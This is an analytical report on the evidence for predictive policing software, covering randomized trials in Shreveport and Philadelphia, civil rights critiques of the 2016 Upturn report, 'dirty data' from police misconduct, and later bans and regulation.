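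Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in districts with the forecasts and 24 in those without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 was not statistically significant. Its standard error was 53.6, which gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 120 fewer crimes to 90 more. The forecast districts had averaged 357 crimes each in the earlier period, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a quarter.

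The experiment could easily have missed a real reduction in crime, so "no statistically significant effect" does not mean "no effect". RAND put the power of its tests, meaning their chance of detecting an effect that exists, at between 0.1 and 0.3. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Crime would have had to fall by about 30 percent for the experiment to detect it reliably. A 10 percent reduction, which many police chiefs would welcome, would probably have gone undetected.

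RAND also looked at the first four months separately. In the two districts with the more intensive patrols, property crime was 35 percent lower than in their matched districts, a statistically significant difference. The researchers warned against giving this result much weight, because they had run many comparisons after seeing the data and property crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much at other times in the previous five years. The pattern reversed in November. If the early drop was real, it could have come from the additional hours or the officers' tactics rather than from the forecasts.

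Robinson and Koepke reported both RAND studies accurately and drew a suitably cautious conclusion. The Chicago study covered the first version of a list that the police barely used, and the Shreveport study was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

### HunchLab in Philadelphia

In a larger randomized trial, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested HunchLab in 20 Philadelphia police districts, with five in each of four groups. In the first group, officers heard at roll call which boxes the software had chosen. The second group also had a marked car dedicated to those boxes, and the third had an unmarked one. The fourth had no access to the forecasts and carried on as usual. The trial covered property crime for three months in summer 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter. Its patrols ended seven months before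 Upturn's report came out.

Marked cars had the most promising result. Property crime in and immediately around the boxes was 31 percent lower than expected relative to the control districts, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 73 percent lower to 78 percent higher, so the result was not statistically significant. The other two approaches made little difference to property crime. Violent crime was 4 to 56 percent higher than in the control districts under all three approaches, but none of these differences was significant either.

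The percentages sound large because there were so few crimes. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the trial, said the 31 percent represented three crimes over three months in three patrolled boxes. On about 40 percent of daytime shifts, an entire control district had no property crime, but the researchers still required the software to choose three boxes. They also allowed some random variation in its choices because officers elsewhere had complained of boredom. Both decisions reduced its accuracy.

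CrimeSolutions rates the Philadelphia program "Ineffective". The site's summary describes the fall in property crime and some of the rises in violent crime as statistically significant, which contradicts the published paper. "Inconclusive" would be a fairer description.

### What a forecast adds to a hot spot map

The case for forecasting starts from hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the small areas where most crime occurs. CrimeSolutions rates it effective at reducing overall crime. If patrols work in places with a lot of past crime, they should also work in places where a forecast correctly predicts crime. Jabri's finding that patrols in PredPol's boxes reduced serious crime fits this argument.

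Ratcliffe added at the workshop that predictive policing should be compared with what police already do, not with an absence of policing. A sergeant who sends extra officers to a neighborhood on a hunch is also making a prediction, with biases that nobody can inspect. This is a good argument for using data but a weaker one for buying complicated software, since Ratcliffe also cited Swedish research in which past crime alone predicted future crime well.

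R Street sees more promise in risk terrain modeling, which maps features that tend to attract crime, such as liquor stores, bus stops and vacant buildings. It reports that police reduced crime in several cities, including Newark and Kansas City, by tailoring their response to the places this method identified. Such a map can also help identify remedies other than patrol, such as dealing with a vacant building. For person-based systems, R Street points to focused deterrence, which directly warns people at high risk and offers them help. Most of the two dozen evaluations in one review found that it reduced violence. Chicago's home visits resembled this approach, but in the programs that RAND reviewed, police and community members had chosen the people without an algorithm. R Street calls predictive policing as a whole "promising, but not yet proven".

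The broadest recent review reached a similar position. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues had found 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six were randomized field trials of a police response, and the other 155 mostly checked forecasts against old data. The six included the Shreveport and Philadelphia studies, a study of traffic crashes, and one that used hospital records to direct police to violence, so few tested the kind of software Upturn had surveyed. Their results ranged from no effect to moderate reductions. Lee concluded that the models can reduce crime, but that the evidence was not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about them.

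Even a clear success in Philadelphia would not have shown that HunchLab was worth buying, because the control districts had no dedicated car, and a car sent to last month's hot spots might have done as well. Shreveport's design came closer to testing whether forecasts work better than recent hot spots. RAND recommended repeating that comparison with the same tactics and patrol hours in both groups and a better chance of detecting a difference.

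## The coalition statement, the dispute over reform, and later law

On the day *Stuck in a Pattern* came out, 17 organizations issued a joint statement of civil rights concerns, which the ACLU published as *Predictive Policing Today* (2016). Upturn helped draft the statement. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an alliance of American civil rights groups, brought the signatories together, according to Common Dreams' *Sounding the Alarm on Predictive Policing* (2016).

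Five other signatories worked mainly on civil rights and justice: the ACLU, the NAACP, Color of Change, 18 Million Rising and the Brennan Center. The remaining 11 were technology, privacy and media groups:

- Center for Democracy & Technology
- Center for Media Justice
- Data & Society Research Institute
- Demand Progress
- Electronic Frontier Foundation
- Free Press
- Media Mobilizing Project
- National Hispanic Media Coalition
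- Open MIC
- Open Technology Institute
- Public Knowledge

The signatories wrote that current systems "reinforce bias and sanitize injustice". This claim was stronger than Robinson and Koepke's cautious ones, and the signatories gave no measurements from any city to support it.

### Secrecy, community needs and the Fourth Amendment

The first of the coalition's six concerns was secrecy. It wanted the public to know what data a system used, what it tried to predict, how its algorithm worked, what officers would do with the forecasts, and which relevant factors nobody was measuring. It objected to vendors who sought gag clauses or who, as a condition of trying the product, asked departments to spend officers' time resisting public records requests. The coalition also wanted a public debate and an independent expert assessment before any department used a system at scale, and continuing assessment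 afterward.

Second, they argued that the systems ignored community needs because most focused narrowly on reported crime. By that measure, a department that halved burglaries through thousands of extra stops would look successful even if residents no longer trusted it. The signatories wanted police to record every use of coercive authority and the demographics of the people involved.

The third concern was constitutional. The Fourth Amendment allows an officer to stop someone briefly only on reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts about that person rather than a hunch. The signatories argued that a computer's judgment never adds a reason for a stop, search or arrest beyond the facts that led to it. Suppose software marks a block because of three burglaries there last week, and an officer on that block sees a man trying door handles. The officer can cite the burglaries and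 the door handles, but counting the software's mark as well would mean counting the burglaries twice. If nobody can explain why the software marked the block, the mark has no weight.

The ACLU's Ezekiel Edwards offered a weaker rule alongside this rule. In *Predictive Policing Software Is More Accurate at Predicting Policing Than Predicting Crime* (2016), he wrote that existing machine predictions had no place in assessing reasonable suspicion, and that even an accurate and unbiased prediction should never establish it alone. The weaker rule would still allow a good forecast to decide a borderline case.

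Courts may be more permissive than either rule. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop but can count toward suspicion. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explained that reasonable suspicion is a deliberately flexible standard and that courts already let officers rely on tips and informants. She expected judges to treat forecasts the same way, so the Fourth Amendment was unlikely to restrain the algorithms. The signatories' rule is therefore better read as a proposal than as settled law.

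Joh also described an officer who concentrates on an area because he remembers earlier forecasts for it. A rule about what officers may cite to justify a stop would do little to change that habit.

### Services, officer misconduct and racial impact

The fourth concern was that police used forecasts to intensify enforcement rather than to meet human needs. The signatories suggested that communities consider using the tools to direct education, job training and health services. Chicago claimed to do something similar through home visits to people on its list. But Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, noted that the same police directive encouraged "the highest possible charges" against anyone arrested after such a visit. They also cited press figures showing that police completed 558 visits in 2016, but only 26 people attended a follow-up "call-in" meeting.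 Over six months that year, four gang raids led to the arrest of 280 people with scores.

Fifth, the signatories complained that most departments had not tried to predict misconduct by their own officers. Robinson praised Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, as an exception. Its police department developed an early intervention system in 2005, according to *The Evolution of Early Intervention Systems (EIS)* (Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department, 2024). The system flagged officers who crossed fixed thresholds, such as a set number of incidents within a given period. Carton, Mahmud and colleagues (2016) objected that the thresholds in such systems came from expert intuition rather than data.

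In 2015 the department joined a University of Chicago program, Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), to build a replacement as part of a White House initiative on police data. The researchers used anonymized records of officers, arrests and complaints. DSSG's *Building a Deeper Police Early Intervention System* lists sustained citizen complaints, excessive force and injuries on duty among the events that such systems try to prevent. The Charlotte radio station WFAE (2016) reported that the model was a random forest. Unlike HunchLab's model, a random forest builds its decision trees independently and averages their predictions.

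StateScoop reported that the new model outperformed the old system and reduced negative interactions with the public. Better predictions alone would not establish that reduction. Researchers would have to compare officers who received counseling with similar officers who didn't, as RAND tried to do for people on Chicago's list. Complaints also share some weaknesses of crime records, since they depend on where an officer works and who is willing to complain.

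A department may not need machine learning for this purpose. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which began working on a similar system with the Chicago police in 2016, found that counting an officer's complaints over the past two years gave most of the benefit of a full predictive model at much lower cost. An officer's entire complaint record was much more predictive than the sustained complaints alone.

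The sixth concern was that nobody was monitoring the systems' racial impact. The signatories wanted continuing public audits of every system in use or under consideration, with results for each racial group and neighborhood, and wanted departments to address any disparities. The later Indianapolis study by one of PredPol's founders suggests that at least part of such an audit was feasible.

### The report's four recommendations

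Robinson and Koepke's own proposals were shorter. In his summary for Upturn, Robinson listed four:

1. more independent and rigorous validation of predictive techniques
2. more data in the systems that reflect community priorities
3. more public engagement, locally and nationally, about risks and benefits
4. informed public approval before deployment

The first three overlap heavily with the coalition statement. The fourth is more demanding, because a city can hold the public debate the signatories wanted and still buy the software over residents' objections. Robinson and Koepke's list has no equivalent of the constitutional rule or the racial audits. Neither they nor the signatories called for a general ban. Edwards came closest, urging departments to "hit pause" until they had addressed the concerns.

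### The reply from Los Angeles

On 7 December 2016 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a reply that rejected this whole approach. The Los Angeles organizers wanted to abolish police surveillance and argued that attempts to reform new technologies "only legitimize" their expansion.

The organizers accused Robinson and Koepke of taking a commercial product for granted, without asking who profited from it or whose safety it was supposed to protect. They pointed out that professors had co-founded PredPol and invented risk terrain modeling. They wanted an investigation of everyone with a financial interest, and of the federal and state grants that paid for the tools. They also traced PredPol to counterinsurgency programs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and criticized theories of crime that focused on individual choices while neglecting race, class and corporate crime.

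The organizers objected to the report's sources partly because they disagreed with it about who counted as an expert. The report cited a police research forum and the magazine *The Police Chief*, but the organizers thought focus groups, surveys and first-hand accounts from residents should have been central.

They were most alarmed that police might get more data. They understood the report to propose that departments use public health information and victimization surveys, which ask people about crimes they may not have reported. They replied that police were not trained to handle health needs and should not see what survivors had chosen to keep from them. As a warning, they cited a 2015 audit of the Los Angeles police's suspicious activity reports. More than 30 percent of the reports sent to a regional intelligence center concerned Black people, in a city where fewer than one in ten residents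 is Black.

The organizers demanded a ban on new surveillance technology, an end to existing programs, and full disclosure, including notice to the people and groups targeted. They also wanted reparations for those whose rights police had violated, and they wanted surveillance funding moved to housing, health, education and jobs.

The charge about commercial products applies more to the recommendations than to the findings. Robinson did not trust the vendors' claims, and he separated RAND's studies from those by people who built the tools, several of which "unsurprisingly" found a benefit. But recommending validation and public approval as conditions for using a product implies that some version of it could be legitimate, which the organizers did not accept. Their complaint about consultation is also valid, because recommending future public engagement does not make up for the report's lack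 of evidence from residents.

The charge about data is partly right. Robinson and Koepke did recommend more data, though some of it would have been about the police, such as records of their use of force and victims' opinions of the officers they met. Those records would help residents hold officers to account, while health records could expose residents to more scrutiny. The signatories had partly anticipated this problem by asking that any use of predictive tools to allocate services take account of communities' privacy. But they also praised using data to identify people with mental illness for treatment, which raises the same worry about who would hold the information.

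The organizers also said that Robinson and Koepke's report understated structural racism. Whether or not it did, the ACLU and its fellow signatories had described American policing as "systemically biased against communities of color" and in desperate need of fundamental change. The signatories and the organizers agreed on much of what was wrong with policing but disagreed about whether better rules could help.

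Upturn later moved closer to the organizers' position. In June 2020 its executive director, Harlan Yu, testified before the District of Columbia's council in favor of "a significant reduction in taxpayer spending on police surveillance technologies". Upturn described this as consistent with local Black-led organizers' calls to defund the police.

### "Dirty data" in 13 jurisdictions

Richardson and colleagues pointed out that some police records came from illegal police activity, a more serious problem than the one Robinson and Koepke had described. They used "dirty data" to mean records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including false reports, planted evidence and manipulated crime statistics.

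They identified 13 jurisdictions where police had developed or used predictive systems during a period that overlapped with official investigations, court orders or other documentation of misconduct. They then checked whether records from the years of misconduct were available to the software. In nine places they were, and in the other four the evidence was inconclusive. Four of the 13 show how much the strength of the link varied:

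| Jurisdiction | Years of unlawful or biased practices | Predictive system | Link to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2011–2016 | Strategic Subject List | Used arrests and other police data |
| New Orleans | 2005–2011 | Palantir, 2012–2018 | Used the department's data |
| Seattle | 2009–2011 | PredPol, from 2013 | Used crime data going back to 2008 |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 2007–2011 and 2014–2017 | PredPol in the city of Mesa, from 2016 | Unclear, though Mesa shared data with the county sheriff |

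New Orleans also shows why Robinson and Koepke wanted public approval. The data company Palantir supplied its software for free, under a contract that key city officials and the public did not know about. The city canceled the contract in 2018 after a public backlash.

Richardson and colleagues established a risk but did not estimate how much cleaner data would have changed any forecast. They acknowledged that they could not confirm that any system had used the Maricopa County sheriff's records. In Seattle, federal investigators found a pattern of excessive force but made no finding of racial bias, and excessive force does not necessarily distort burglary records.

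Their evidence weakens the PredPol founders' defense of using reported crime as an input, because officers still decide how to classify what the public reports. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012. There is no evidence that PredPol used those records, but leaving out drug arrests would not have corrected the errors in them.

Richardson and colleagues also found that none of the legal agreements they reviewed restricted the later use of data from the years of misconduct, even where the police had to change their practices. They proposed that future settlements include such a restriction.

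Advocates quoted *Stuck in a Pattern* within days of its release, and legal scholars have since cited it in discussing the spread of predictive policing. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* cites Edwards's essay and Upturn's later analysis of Chicago's list, but bases its conclusions on court records and federal investigations rather than on the 2016 report.

### Bans, standards and approval

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020. Their chief cited the financial pressure of the pandemic, though the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and others had campaigned against the software for years. The department did not give up on the general idea, as its strategic plan for 2019 to 2021 listed "enhancing data-driven policing" as the first activity in its effort to reduce crime.

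In June 2020 Santa Cruz, whose police had helped develop PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The council could still approve a tool if it found that peer-reviewed research supported the tool and that its use would protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. That exception resembles Robinson and Koepke's combination of validation and public approval. The resemblance does not establish that the report influenced Santa Cruz, or Oakland, which passed its own ban in January 2021. By the time they acted, both councils had several more years of research and campaigning to draw on, and the protests after the murder of George Floyd had changed the politics of policing.

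A University of Michigan memo (2024) found that both commercial and in-house software still varied greatly and lacked standardization and government accountability. At the National Academies workshop that year, several speakers made proposals similar to those of 2016. Jens Ludwig, a University of Chicago economist, wanted a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of police algorithms, much as regulators do with drugs. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, argued that place-based systems needed democratic approval, rules set in advance and audits, and should not use data on crimes discovered by police. The closing chapter of the proceedings does not mention *Stuck in a Pattern*, so the agreement is better evidence that the proposals were sound than that the report was influential.

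The workshop also gave some support to both sides of the 2016 dispute. Ferguson said that communities with high crime had been among the first to identify the problems, as the Los Angeles organizers would have expected. But Nancy La Vigne, a criminologist, described a project in Newark in which residents used a map of gun violence to ask why it clustered around corner stores. They interviewed owners and customers, the project installed lighting, and certain violent crimes fell. The residents used a forecast for something other than enforcement, though her account does not establish that the lighting caused the fall in crime.

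Charlotte Gill of George Mason University pointed out that judging such projects by crime records can make a successful partnership look like a failure, because residents who come to trust the police may report more crimes. Her point strengthens the case for measuring community priorities directly. According to the National Academies, she also wanted engagement to start before a department buys a system.

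Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A police department with a list like Chicago's could argue that its system is not based "solely" on profiling because officers also review the names. The prohibition generally does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not have stopped PredPol's maps.

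The Act does not bind Britain, which has been expanding its use of prediction. In April 2025 Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice project to predict which people might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only for research. In August the government announced plans for a crime map of England and Wales by 2030. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, a kind of sharing that the Los Angeles organizers had objected to in 2016.

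American cities were still working out local rules in late 2026, often for AI in general. In Portland, Oregon, the council president proposed a year-long pause on new AI contracts (The Portland Focal, *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools*, 2026). Councilors in Somerville, Massachusetts, introduced a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports (Cortez, *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*, 2026).

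A 2021 Boston ordinance requires the police to get the city council's permission for surveillance technology, much as Robinson and Koepke wanted. But Miller (2026) reported in *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* that officials had repeatedly acquired and used such tools without asking first. In September 2026 Councillor Ben Weber filed amendments to prevent this, with the support of all but one of his colleagues.
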